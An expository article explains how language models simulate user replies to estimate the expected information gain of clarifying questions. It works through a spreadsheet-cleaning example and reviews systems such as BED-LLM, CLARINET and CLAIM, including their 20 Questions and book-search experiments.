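# Simulating user answers with language models to estimate how informative a question is

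## What does it mean to measure a question by simulated answers?

People often give computer assistants ambiguous requests. An assistant can ask a clarifying question, but every question takes some of the user's time, and many would yield little information. One way to choose is to predict the user's reply to each possible question before asking any. The assistant lists the things the user might mean, estimates how a user with each meaning would reply, and works out how much the reply should narrow the list. In many systems since 2023, a language model, a program that predicts text, makes the estimates. The calculation predates these systems and comes from Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses an experiment by how much the experimenter should expect to learn from it. Here the clarifying question serves as the experiment and the user's reply as the data.

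### One request with four readings

Suppose a user uploads a list of customers and writes "clean up this spreadsheet". The user may want the assistant to remove duplicate rows, fix the formatting, remove empty rows or correct wrong values. Each is a *hypothesis* about what the user wants. (In other applications, a hypothesis can be a person's taste in films or the animal a player has in mind in a guessing game.) The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the user's next reply. The four hypotheses are equally likely given this request, so each has a prior of 0.25.

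*Entropy* measures the assistant's uncertainty in bits:

H(h) = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

The sum is over the hypotheses h. A fair yes/no choice has 1 bit of entropy. Four equally likely hypotheses have 2 bits, because two fair yes/no choices identify one of them. If one hypothesis has probability 1, the entropy is 0 bits.

To compare questions, the assistant also needs *answer likelihoods*. An answer likelihood is the probability that a user gives a particular reply to a particular question if a given hypothesis about that user is true. For example, a user who wants duplicates or empty rows removed will nearly always answer yes to "Should any rows be removed?", while a user who cares about fonts or wrong values will nearly always answer no. There will be exceptions, because people misread questions and someone who mainly wants better formatting may also want a few rows removed. "Should it look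 professional?" separates these users much less well, because few people object to a professional-looking spreadsheet and users focused on something else could answer either way. The table gives illustrative figures.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of yes to "Should any rows be removed?" | Probability of yes to "Should it look professional?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
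| Fix formatting | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Remove empty rows | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Correct wrong values | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Once a reply r to a question q arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new set of probabilities, the posterior:

p(h | r, q) = p(h) × p(r | h, q) / p(r | q)

The divisor is the overall probability of the reply, which is the average of the answer likelihoods weighted by the prior. For the question about rows, the overall probability of a yes is 0.5. After a yes, the probability of "remove duplicates" becomes 0.25 × 0.95 / 0.5, or 0.475. "Remove empty rows" also rises to 0.475, and the other two hypotheses fall to 0.025 each. A yes to the question about looking professional changes the probabilities far less, raising "fix formatting" from 0.25 to 0.30.

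### Two ways to calculate the expected gain

The assistant has to choose its question before it has the reply, so it averages over the replies it might get. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy over the hypotheses now, minus the entropy that will remain on average after the reply:

EIG(q) = H(h) − Σ p(r | q) H(h | r, q)

The sum is over the possible replies. In the spreadsheet example, the entropy starts at 2 bits. Because the figures are symmetrical, either a yes or a no to the question about rows leaves 1.29 bits, so the expected gain is 0.71 bits.

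The same number comes out of a calculation that looks quite different, one that measures entropy over the replies:

EIG(q) = H(r | q) − Σ p(h) H(r | h, q)

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the user will say. The sum, which now runs over the hypotheses, is the uncertainty about the reply that would remain, on average, if the assistant already knew what the user wanted. For "Should any rows be removed?", a yes and a no are equally likely overall, which gives 1.00 bit. If the assistant knew the user's goal, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of the less likely reply, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The difference is again 0.71 bits. For "Should it look professional?", the overall probability of a yes is 0.575, so the reply is almost as uncertain, at 0.98 bits. But knowing the user's goal would only reduce that uncertainty to 0.96 bits, so the question gains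 0.02 bits.

Both formulas average the logarithm of a ratio over every pairing of a hypothesis with a reply. In the version with entropy over hypotheses, the ratio is p(h | r, q) / p(h), the factor by which the reply changes the probability of the hypothesis. In the version with entropy over replies, it is p(r | h, q) / p(r | q), the factor by which the hypothesis changes the probability of the reply. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by p(h) shows that the two ratios are equal. Information theorists call the average *mutual information*. It is symmetrical, so learning the reply reduces the assistant's uncertainty about the goal, on average, by as much as learning the goal would reduce its uncertainty about the reply.

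The choice between them is a matter of convenience, but one can be much more convenient than the other. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that measuring entropy over hypotheses requires a separate posterior for every possible reply to every candidate question. Ten questions with three replies each would need thirty posteriors. Measuring entropy over replies requires only the prior the assistant already has and each new question's row of answer likelihoods. The difference is trivial with four hypotheses, but it matters when the hypotheses are numerous, or are long descriptions over which nobody can compute an entropy reliably, while the replies are still only "yes" and "no".

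*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that when an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, a program can go through them all. When there are too many to list, as with free-text replies, it has to sample outcomes and then estimate the overall probability of each one by further sampling. The standard estimate is biased for any finite number of these inner samples, and it improves slowly as the computing budget grows. This gives designers of clarifying assistants a practical reason to prefer yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

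Houlsby and colleagues also drew an intuition from the version with entropy over replies, which is that the reply to a good question is hard to predict overall but can be predicted confidently under each hypothesis. The hypotheses imply different replies, so the reply helps show which hypothesis is right. Uncertainty about the reply does not by itself make a question informative, as the question about looking professional shows.

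A yes/no question can never gain more than 1 bit. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), a study of question-asking in the game Battleship, describes the ideal yes/no question as one that rules out half of the possible boards. It also notes that a question with many possible replies, such as one asking for the top-left corner of a ship, can gain well over 1 bit. By that standard, the assistant should ask the spreadsheet's owner, "Which of these four do you want?", which could gain up to 2 bits. That would often be sensible, but the measure has no term for the effort of answering, and maximising it alone can produce absurd questions. In *Question Asking as Program Generation*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017) found that their Battleship model then favoured long arithmetical questions, such as one asking for the length of the red ship plus ten times that of the blue ship plus a hundred times that of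 the purple one. The answer would reveal all three lengths in a single number, but few people would want to work it out. The researchers added a penalty for complexity.

Expected information gain also treats all mistakes alike. Deleting customers whom the user wanted to keep is worse than choosing the wrong font, but entropy gives both the same weight. The expected value of perfect information instead multiplies the probability of each reply by how useful that reply would be and adds up the results. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applies this measure to clarifying questions on technical help forums. If someone needs help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system, asking which version of Ubuntu they run is a good question. Asking whether they run a specific version with a specific kernel and processor type is a poor one, because the probable reply is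 "no" or "I do not know", and neither helps much. Like expected information gain, this measure depends on predicted replies.

### The loop, and where the simulated replies enter

In a conversation, the assistant runs the calculation in a loop. It proposes hypotheses and then candidate questions, and simulates the reply to each question under each hypothesis to obtain the answer likelihoods. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates the probabilities of the hypotheses when the user replies. Then it either acts on the most probable hypothesis or repeats the loop.

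A question's score can change from one turn to the next. Suppose users who want duplicates removed answer yes to "Are the unwanted rows copies of other rows?" with probability 0.95, users who want empty rows removed with probability 0.05, and the rest with probability 0.5. At the start, this question scores 0.36 bits, about half as much as asking whether any rows should be removed. After a yes to that broader question, it scores 0.68 bits, because the remaining uncertainty is almost entirely between duplicates and empty rows.

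Choosing the best next question is a greedy strategy because it ignores what the assistant might ask later. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the best whole set of queries is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, but they cite results showing that the greedy strategy can come close to the optimum. Rainforth and colleagues add that if the assistant updates its whole model consistently, the expected gains of the successive steps add up to the expected gain of the entire sequence.

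This loop uses simulated replies to score questions, and many systems use them again to update on the user's answer. When the user says yes, the assistant applies Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of that yes under each hypothesis. The assistant looks up these probabilities in the same table of answer likelihoods that it used to pick the question. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019) built such a system in *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions*. An error in the table can lead the assistant to pick the wrong question and can also distort what it concludes from the reply.

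Yu and colleagues made a simplifying assumption that most such systems share in some form: the reply depends only on the question and the hypothesis, not on earlier exchanges. They conceded that this is unlikely to hold in real conversations. In the spreadsheet example, after a yes to "Should any rows be removed?", the formula assigns 0.17 bits to asking the same question again, as though the user would answer afresh. A real user would repeat the yes, and the assistant would learn almost nothing. If the user did say no the second time, the two replies would cancel, and all four hypotheses would return to a probability of 0.25. So a single reply can increase the entropy, even though the expected gain of a question is never negative.

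*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a different update. A labelling function marks each candidate as yes, no or pass for a given question, where pass means the question is ambiguous or has no clear answer for that candidate. The update then gives high weight to candidates that fit the reply, low weight to those that contradict it and intermediate weight to those marked pass.

*CLAIM* (2026) departs further from the scheme because it has no list of hypotheses about the user. Several language models answer the original request, and a program groups their answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The same models then receive a simulated user reply to a clarifying question and answer again. *CLAIM* takes the drop in entropy as the question's gain. The entropy measures disagreement among the models' answers, which is a reasonable proxy for uncertainty about the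 user when each possible meaning of the request leads to a different answer. It is a weaker proxy when the models agree because they all make the same guess about what the user meant.

### Answer model, user simulator and person

Three different parties can produce a "user reply" in this research, and descriptions of the method easily run them together.

The *answer model* is part of the assistant. It outputs the probability of each answer under every hypothesis on the list, including the false ones, because the assistant does not know which is true. A *user simulator* is a separate model that plays the user in testing or training. It has one goal, which the assistant cannot see, and outputs one reply at a time. The *person* is whoever uses the finished system. A person may want two of the four kinds of cleaning, or a fifth that is not on the list, and may not have decided yet.

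Yu and colleagues' system included all three. It matched customers' queries to help pages and, in another task, identified birds from descriptions. The answer model combined counts of how often annotators had linked a reply to a given page or bird with predictions from a neural network, which filled gaps in the counts by comparing the texts. The simulator drew its replies at random from separate probabilities that the assistant could not access. The researchers estimated these probabilities from annotations that they kept separate from the answer model's data. They also ran the system with human users.

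The separation can be just as clear when both parties are language models. *CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied people trying to find a book they half remember. In the version of the system that used expected information gain, a small model called Flan-T5 answered every candidate question for every candidate book. Another model, GPT-3.5, played the user. It was given the true book's description without the title and told to answer as someone with a vague memory of the book.

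The simulated answers depend heavily on the simulator's instructions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives its simulator the true meaning of an ambiguous question along with some background text. The simulator must reply in one sentence, use only that information, and dismiss any question the background does not answer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a simulator during training to teach a model which questions to ask. The reward for a question is how much the exchange raises the probability that the model assigns to the true goal. If the simulator revealed the goal in response to any generic question, the model would be rewarded without learning to ask useful ones. The paper's simulator therefore reveals task details only when a question is specific and relevant.

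The two artificial roles are easy to confuse because a single language model can fill both. A prompt that describes a user who wants duplicates removed, and then asks that user a question, can be used both to fill in the assistant's table and to play the user in an experiment. But if one model does both, the assistant will predict the simulated user's answers unusually well, so success in the test is weak evidence that it will succeed with people. Rainforth and colleagues note that the effectiveness of experimental design in general depends on how closely the model matches the process that generates the data, which here is a person answering a question. A difference between the answer model's probabilities and those of the people who actually reply is called *misspecification*.

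### From Lindley to language models

The measure goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he applied entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, to a scientist's uncertainty, expressed as a prior. He had in mind experiments whose purpose "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he brought the idea into a more general theory of experimental design in 1972. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits José Bernardo with justifying the measure in terms of decisions in 1979.

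A physicist who uses Lindley's measure usually has a theory that gives the probability of each reading on an instrument. No such theory exists for what people say when an assistant asks them about a spreadsheet, so designers of question-asking systems have had to find substitutes. Rothe and colleagues avoided the problem by working with the game Battleship. They wrote each question as a small program, ran it on every possible board, and for each board gave the program's output probability one and every other answer probability zero. In *Answerer in Questioner's Mind*, Lee, Heo and Zhang (2018) trained a neural network to approximate the other player's answers about a photograph, and a year later Yu and colleagues used annotators. In *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries*, Padmakumar and Mooney (2020) took their answer likelihoods from an image classifier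 for clothes. They used the classifier's probability that a garment is pink as the probability that a shopper looking for that garment would say yes to "pink".

Each of these substitutes needed a formal game or training data for its own domain, and nobody has annotated replies for every request a user might type. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems since 2023 that use a general-purpose language model to predict the replies instead, and introduces another. The hypothesis and the question go into a prompt as ordinary text, and the model's predictions of the reply replace the domain-specific table.

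## How does a language model supply the probability of each answer?

To predict one reply about the spreadsheet, the assistant might prompt a language model with "A user wants duplicate rows removed from a list of customers. Would this user answer yes or no to the question 'Should any rows be removed?'" It then has to turn the model's response into a probability. It does this for each combination of hypothesis and question, so four hypotheses and ten questions require forty predictions.

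### What the prompt contains

Choudhury and colleagues include the hypothesis and the question in this prompt but leave out the rest of the conversation. They argue that a full description of the goal usually contains everything the model needs to predict the reply, and that extra text can shift the prediction in unwanted ways. They tested this with five models on three versions of the guessing game 20 Questions. Leaving out the history gave the higher success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, but one model guessing celebrities succeeded 84 per cent of the time without the history and 70 per cent with it. The history belongs in the prompt if the hypothesis covers only part of what matters, for example if the assistant wants to know just one fact about the user. Earlier replies may then help to predict the next one even when the prompt states that fact.

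Leaving out the history also saves money. The prediction then depends only on the wording of the hypothesis and the question, so a program can store and reuse it. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans more than one question ahead and would request many of the same predictions repeatedly if it didn't store them.

Most designers also fix the possible replies in advance, so that a program can go through them all. In a task about film tastes, Choudhury and colleagues had the model write each question with four possible answers, labelled A to D. Option E was always "none of the above". Without it, a user who fit none of the four answers would have to pick a wrong one, and the assistant would treat that choice as evidence. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' help-page system, a customer asked about a phone's operating system could answer "Not applicable".

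Good answer options can be hard to write. Arnould and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions improved their system's results in 20 Questions but worsened them in a murder-mystery game, apparently because the model often wrote overlapping options. If two options are both true of the same suspect, the choice between them is partly arbitrary, so the predicted probabilities mean little.

### Reading the probability or counting replies

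A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called *softmax* converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the prompt calls for a yes or a no, a program can read the probabilities of those two tokens. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.90, "no" has 0.05 and irrelevant tokens share the rest, rescaling the first two to add up to 1 gives 0.947 for yes and 0.053 for no. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the options, however many there are.

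If a provider does not reveal token probabilities, the program can run the same prompt many times and count the replies. This works with any model, but small samples are unreliable. If the model's probability of yes is 0.95, ten samples will all be yes about 60 per cent of the time, and the program will record a probability of 1. A hundred samples reduce the standard error to about two percentage points, but the program then needs a hundred replies for every pairing in the table.

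The simplest approach is to take one reply for each pairing and treat it as certain. Choudhury and colleagues list five systems from 2023 to 2025 that made this assumption. The model only has to output a label, but the label doesn't show any uncertainty, so a user who would say yes 51 per cent of the time is treated the same as one who would say yes 99 per cent of the time.

Arnould and colleagues instead prompt the model to write the probability as a number, which a program then extracts from the text. This also works with any model, and it preserves uncertainty that a single label would leave out. But the number is generated text, and Arnould and colleagues generated all text with a setting that makes the output partly random, so the same prompt could produce 0.8 one time and 0.9 another. Storing predictions for reuse keeps the first number in the table even if it was an unlucky draw.

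### Scoring a whole reply

Some questions need a free-text answer rather than a multiple-choice letter or a yes or no. In the version of CLARINET that used expected information gain, Chi and colleagues had Flan-T5, a small model, answer each question in free text for each candidate book. They summed the logits of the tokens in each answer and applied softmax to the sums to get the answer likelihoods.

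Summed logits are a poor substitute for probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit at one step changes the sum but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Summing the log probabilities of the tokens instead would fix this, but longer replies would still score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a one-token reply has a probability of 0.8 and a seven-token reply has a probability of 0.21, even if both mean yes. Free text also divides the probability of one meaning among many wordings. "Yes", "I think so" and "it was, as far as I remember" count as three replies, so the probabilities can suggest uncertainty about the answer when only the phrasing is uncertain.

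The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Scoring one question against all 1,877 books in Chi and colleagues' catalogue would require 1,877 generated replies. They built this version as a baseline, and CLARINET's own method avoids the calculation. During training, the researchers know which book the user wants, so the user simulator needs to answer each candidate question for that book only. They kept a question if the reply moved the book into the top ten search results or raised it by ten places, and trained Flan-T5 to write questions like the ones they kept. The trained system writes its question without simulating any replies.

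In tests with a simulated user, CLARINET ranked the right book first 17 per cent more often, in relative terms, than the baselines that scored each question. This is weak evidence against expected information gain in general, because the baseline's answer likelihoods came from a small model released in 2022 and a crude way of scoring text. Better likelihoods might have closed the gap.

Chi and colleagues also compared two ways of using the replies, with questions picked at random. When they updated the probabilities of the books by Bayes' rule, the right book's ranking tended to get worse as the conversation went on, although more information should have improved it. They attribute this to accumulated errors, since one misleading reply can shift the probabilities too far for later replies to correct. They had more success when GPT-3.5 summarised the whole conversation as a new description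 of the book, which the system used as a new search query.

### Counting what people said

For the help-page task, Yu and colleagues got the counts in their answer model from crowd workers. Experts listed tags such as "international roaming", and a program turned each tag into a question such as "Is it about international roaming?" The workers marked which replies fit each help page. If eight of ten workers link a page with international roaming, the observed frequency of a yes for that page is 0.8.

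The answer model mixes this frequency with the neural network's prediction:

p(r | h, q) = λ × observed frequency + (1 − λ) × predicted probability

The network gives a reply a high probability if the question and reply together resemble the text of the page. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between this probability and the share of workers who gave the reply. Suppose none of five workers gave a certain reply for a page, the network gives that reply a probability of 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The combined probability is 0.1, so the reply does not rule out the page when a customer gives it.

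Asking up to five questions more than doubled the system's accuracy, compared with asking none, when a simulator played the user, and improved it by over 90 per cent with human users. The advantage of this approach over the others is that its probabilities start from human judgements. However, the workers were imagining what a customer would say, and someone with a broken phone may answer differently.

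### The dispute over token probabilities

Choudhury and colleagues read token probabilities from the model whenever they can, because of a statistical result called the Rao–Blackwell theorem. When expected information gain is estimated from sampled replies, random error comes both from which hypotheses the program drew and from which replies the model gave. Reading the probabilities removes the error from the replies. By the theorem, the resulting estimate never has higher variance than one based on sampled replies, and it usually has lower variance.

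Arnould and colleagues object that modern models trained to follow instructions either do not expose their token probabilities or produce "heavily collapsed" ones, with nearly all the probability on one reply. Collapsed probabilities are little more informative than a single label. If real users with a certain goal would say "yes" 95 per cent of the time but the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9999, the calculation will treat a "no" from such a user as almost impossible.

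A standard fix is to divide the logits by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. With two options, a temperature of 3 turns 0.9999 into 0.96. Padmakumar and Mooney applied a correction of this kind to their image classifier for clothes. But choosing a good temperature requires examples of real replies, which designers use language models to avoid collecting.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* notes that a model's probabilities for passages of text often change with typos and length, which are unrelated to meaning. Its system, REVOIR, therefore has a language model rate in words how well each hypothesis about the user's goal fits the conversation, and weights the hypothesis by the resulting score. To evaluate a question, REVOIR draws a hypothesis, generates one reply from a user with that goal, and repeats this to average over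 the possible replies.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The Rao–Blackwell argument concerns how precisely a program measures the model's own probabilities, not how well those probabilities predict the user's answer. The complaint about typos and length applies mainly to answers written as whole sentences, since single-letter answers are all the same length. The complaint about collapse is more serious for multiple-choice questions. Arnould and colleagues support their choice by citing other research in which written probabilities performed better, but neither their experiments nor those of Choudhury and colleagues compare the two methods within the same system. With some commercial models there is no choice between the methods, because the provider does not reveal the model's probabilities.

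### BED-LLM from start to finish

BED-LLM, a system built by Choudhury and colleagues, plays 20 Questions with only the information that the hidden target is an animal, a celebrity or a "thing". It has no list of possible targets, so the language model has to supply the hypotheses as well as the predicted replies.

BED-LLM aims for at least 15 hypotheses at each turn. It asks the model for a whole list at once, in a prompt that calls for variety, and repeats the request if it needs more names. Asking for one name at a time tends to produce repeats. In one example, the researchers drew 200 names separately after two questions about a celebrity, and a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, accounted for most of them.

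Language models also propose names that contradict what the user has said. When told that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. BED-LLM therefore computes the likelihood of every earlier reply under each new hypothesis, and discards the hypothesis if any of these likelihoods is below 0.2. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay on the list if they pass the same test on the latest reply. BED-LLM then gives all the remaining hypotheses equal probability.

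This filter replaces Bayes' rule. In the spreadsheet example, a yes to "Should any rows be removed?" eliminates the hypotheses about formatting and wrong values, because its probability under each was only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The remaining two get 0.5 each. Repeating the question would now score 0 bits, since a yes is equally likely under both, whereas it still scored 0.17 bits under Bayes' rule. But mild evidence doesn't change the probabilities under this filter. A yes to "Should it look professional?" had a probability of at least 0.5 under every hypothesis, so it would eliminate none of them and leave all four at 0.25. That reply could affect the list only by changing which new hypotheses the model proposes.

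With the list ready, the model writes 15 candidate questions. The prompt shows it the hypotheses and asks for questions that divide them into roughly equal groups. BED-LLM then estimates the expected information gain of each question:

EIG(q) ≈ H(p̂(r | q)) − (1/N) Σ H(p(r | hₙ, q))

The sum runs over the N hypotheses, and p̂(r | q) is the unweighted average of their answer likelihoods. This formula applies the version with entropy over replies to a sample of equally probable hypotheses. With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, there are 225 hypothesis-question pairs per turn.

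Choudhury and colleagues advise against skipping the average and asking the model directly how an unknown user would reply, because the direct prediction may not match the predictions for individual hypotheses. Suppose the model directly gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, which has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while the replies under the separate hypotheses have an average entropy of 0.29 bits. The question's estimated gain would be 0.08 − 0.29 = −0.21 bits, but expected information gain cannot be negative when all the probabilities belong to one consistent probability model.

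Fifteen hypotheses may be enough even when the target could be any animal, because BED-LLM only has to find the best question. Its estimates can be rough as long as they rank the questions correctly. In one game about a celebrity, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85. This is only one example, and it doesn't show what happens when the true target is missing from the list.

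BED-LLM asks the selected question, adds the reply to the history and starts again. If only one hypothesis remains after filtering, the method asks whether it is the answer, and a wrong guess uses one of the 20 questions.

### The 20 Questions experiments

Choudhury and colleagues used 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. OpenAI's o3 model generated the animals; the celebrities and things came from an earlier study. A separate copy of the questioner's model, or in some runs a different model, played the user. It received the target and one question at a time, but none of the questioner's reasoning. After each turn, the researchers recorded the questioner's best guess without telling it whether the guess was right.

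The six questioners were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. All six date from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The comparisons between methods are more useful because each comparison holds the model fixed.

BED-LLM beat direct prompting, in which the model just writes its next question, in all 18 combinations of model and target set. The smallest improvement was 16 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on the "things" set, and the largest was 72 points, for Mistral-Large on the "celebrities" set. BED-LLM also beat variants that left out the uncertainty remaining under each hypothesis.

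BED-LLM's improvement over direct prompting requires more computation. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting. Most of the extra computation goes into generating hypotheses and predicting replies. A version in which the model chose whichever of the same candidate questions it judged most informative took 45 minutes, but identified 61 per cent of the animals, compared with 95 per cent for BED-LLM.

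Hypotheses were harder to define in the film task, where each one was a paragraph about a person's tastes. BED-LLM worked with at least five of these paragraphs and eight candidate questions per turn. The model o3 wrote the 200 true profiles from real ratings on the website MovieLens. After each reply, BED-LLM recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them according to the hidden profile. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, although the advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions.

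### Why not predict the goal from the reply?

The assistant could also ask the model first how the user is likely to reply, and then what the user probably wants given each possible reply. Choudhury and colleagues call this the *data–estimation* pairing. BED-LLM instead uses what they call the *prior–likelihood* pairing, which starts from hypotheses about what the user wants and predicts replies.

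In probability theory, the direction makes no difference:

p(h) × p(r | h, q) = p(r | q) × p(h | r, q)

Both sides of the equation are the probability that the user has a certain goal and gives a certain reply. But with a language model, each of the four terms comes from a different prompt, so the model's responses may not be consistent with each other.

Suppose the spreadsheet's owner wants either duplicates removed or the formatting fixed, with a probability of 0.5 each. If the model predicts that someone who wants duplicates removed will say yes to deleting rows with probability 0.95, the combined probability of that goal and a yes is 0.475. If the model instead predicts the answer first, it might give a yes a probability of 0.7 and then, given the yes, give "remove duplicates" a probability of 0.8, which makes the same combined probability 0.56.

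The second direction also changes the prior. If the model still gives "remove duplicates" a probability of 0.1 after a no, the overall probability of that goal is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, when it should be 0.5. A different question would give a different figure, so the assistant's estimate of what the user wants would depend on a question it had not yet asked.

Choudhury and colleagues prefer their direction mainly because it measures the model's uncertainty as an entropy over a few short replies. The reverse direction requires an entropy over hypotheses, so the program must compute the probability of each complete name or description under every possible reply. They did not attempt this for paragraphs about film tastes because they considered it too computationally demanding and the resulting entropy too meaningless. Even for animals, the reverse direction took more than 41 hours with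 Qwen2.5-72B, over 16 times as long as BED-LLM.

It was also less accurate. The table gives the percentage of targets that two of the models identified.

| Model and targets | BED-LLM | Predicting goals from replies | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, animals | 93 | 70 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, celebrities | 86 | 55 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, things | 64 | 26 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, animals | 95 | 68 | 45 |
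| Qwen2.5-72B, celebrities | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, things | 62 | 39 | 32 |

BED-LLM outperformed the reverse method in all 18 combinations, by 12 to 50 points. The reverse method did worse than direct prompting in four of them, so an elaborate calculation based on poor probabilities can give worse results than no calculation.

The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from measuring entropy in the wrong place, because the two methods also use different distributions over names. BED-LLM scores questions against a varied list of names with equal probabilities, while the reverse method uses the model's own distribution, which is concentrated heavily on a few famous people. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that this concentration hurts the reverse method. They reasonably count the freedom to replace the model's prior as one advantage of their approach, but a reverse method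 with more varied hypotheses might do better than the one they tested.

They also expect the preference to switch when the goals are simple and the replies are not. If a user can want only one of four things but answers in a long paragraph, a model may be better at judging the goal from the paragraph than at estimating the probability of every paragraph the user could have written. The designer can sometimes make the goals simpler. For a coding assistant, the hypothesis could be the program the user wants or that program's output. Many programs produce the same output, so entropy over outputs better reflects what the assistant still needs to know.

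### One simulated reply per question in CLAIM

*CLAIM* scores a question without using answer likelihoods, by measuring how much a simulated reply reduces disagreement among five models' answers. One of the five, DeepSeek-V3, also writes three clarifying questions and one simulated reply to each, and the system keeps the question with the highest score. This takes at most 25 calls to language models, including the initial judgement of whether the request needs clarification.

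Because *CLAIM* uses only one simulated reply per question, it measures the gain from that reply, not the expected gain. Suppose the five models' original answers fall into groups of two, two and one, which gives an entropy of 1.52 bits. If the simulated reply brings four of the models into agreement, the entropy drops to 0.72 bits and the question scores 0.80. Suppose another reply, equally likely from the user, would leave all five models with different answers, raising the entropy to 2.32 bits and giving a score of −0.80. The expected gain is zero, but *CLAIM* would record 0.80 or −0.80 depending on which reply DeepSeek-V3 wrote.

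An unlucky reply does less harm here than it would in a live conversation, because *CLAIM* uses these scores only to build training data. The reply spoils one training example but does not directly determine what a user sees. The researchers trained a smaller model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on about 10,000 examples, and that model asks its questions without simulating anything.

The scores carried useful information. On one benchmark, a model trained on questions that *CLAIM* had selected by this measure asked about the right missing detail in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent without the selection, according to a language model acting as judge. Both versions had completed supervised training but not the final stage of reinforcement learning. On two other benchmarks, the differences were 17 and 21 points.

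## Should a simulated answer be treated as certain?

Many systems simulate one reply per hypothesis and treat it as certain, an assumption called a *deterministic likelihood*. It makes questions much easier to score, and for some questions it does no harm. For others, it produces a high score even though the reply would teach the assistant almost nothing.

### Why certainty favours even splits

Measured over replies, expected information gain is the *reply entropy* minus the *residual uncertainty*, the average uncertainty about the reply that knowing the user's goal would leave. If each hypothesis fixes one reply, anyone who knows the goal also knows the reply, so the residual uncertainty is zero. The score is then just the reply entropy:

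EIG(q) = H(r | q)

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proves the same result for a language model's answers to an ambiguous request, where each interpretation leads to exactly one answer.

For a yes/no question, let p be the share of the hypotheses, weighted by the prior, under which the reply is yes. The reply entropy is then the *binary entropy* of p:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

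A yes/no question scores 0 bits if every hypothesis implies the same reply, and at most 1 bit, when the two replies are equally likely. With 20 equally likely hypotheses, a question that divides them 10 to 10 scores 1 bit, and one that divides them 4 to 16 scores 0.72. The best question therefore splits the hypotheses most evenly. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) extends this result to questions with any fixed number of possible replies, where the best question divides equally likely hypotheses into groups of equal size.

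A program can compute this score by counting labels, but the count is misleading if the goal does not determine the reply. In the spreadsheet example, the probabilities of a yes to "Should it look professional?" were 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and the question provided only 0.02 bits. If the assistant draws one reply for each of the four hypotheses, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting two yeses and two noes, which gives the question a score of one bit. The average score over all possible draws is 0.77 bits, and nearly all of that comes from chance in the draws rather than from differences between the goals.

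### Adding an error rate

Now suppose that each hypothesis implies a correct reply, but users give the opposite reply with probability ε. Users who should say yes do so with probability 1 − ε, and users who should say no say yes with probability ε. The overall probability of a yes is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + ε − 2pε

If the assistant knew the goal, it would still be unsure whether the user had made an error, so the residual uncertainty is h(ε). The expected gain is therefore

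gain = h(p + ε − 2pε) − h(ε)

For "Should any rows be removed?", p is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, which gives 1.00 − 0.29, or 0.71 bits as before.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula for a version of Battleship. One player asks yes/no questions about hidden ships, and a second player, who can see the whole board, answers them. A program translates each question into Python code, so each question has one correct answer for any given board. The paper still allows for errors, because the second player may misread the board, misinterpret the question or miscommunicate the answer.

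They use the same ε for every question, and in that case the errors have no effect on the ranking. The distance of the overall probability from one half is

(p + ε − 2pε) − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

If ε is below 0.5, the errors shrink this distance by the same factor for every question and subtract the same h(ε) from every score, so the question with the most evenly split answers still has the highest score.

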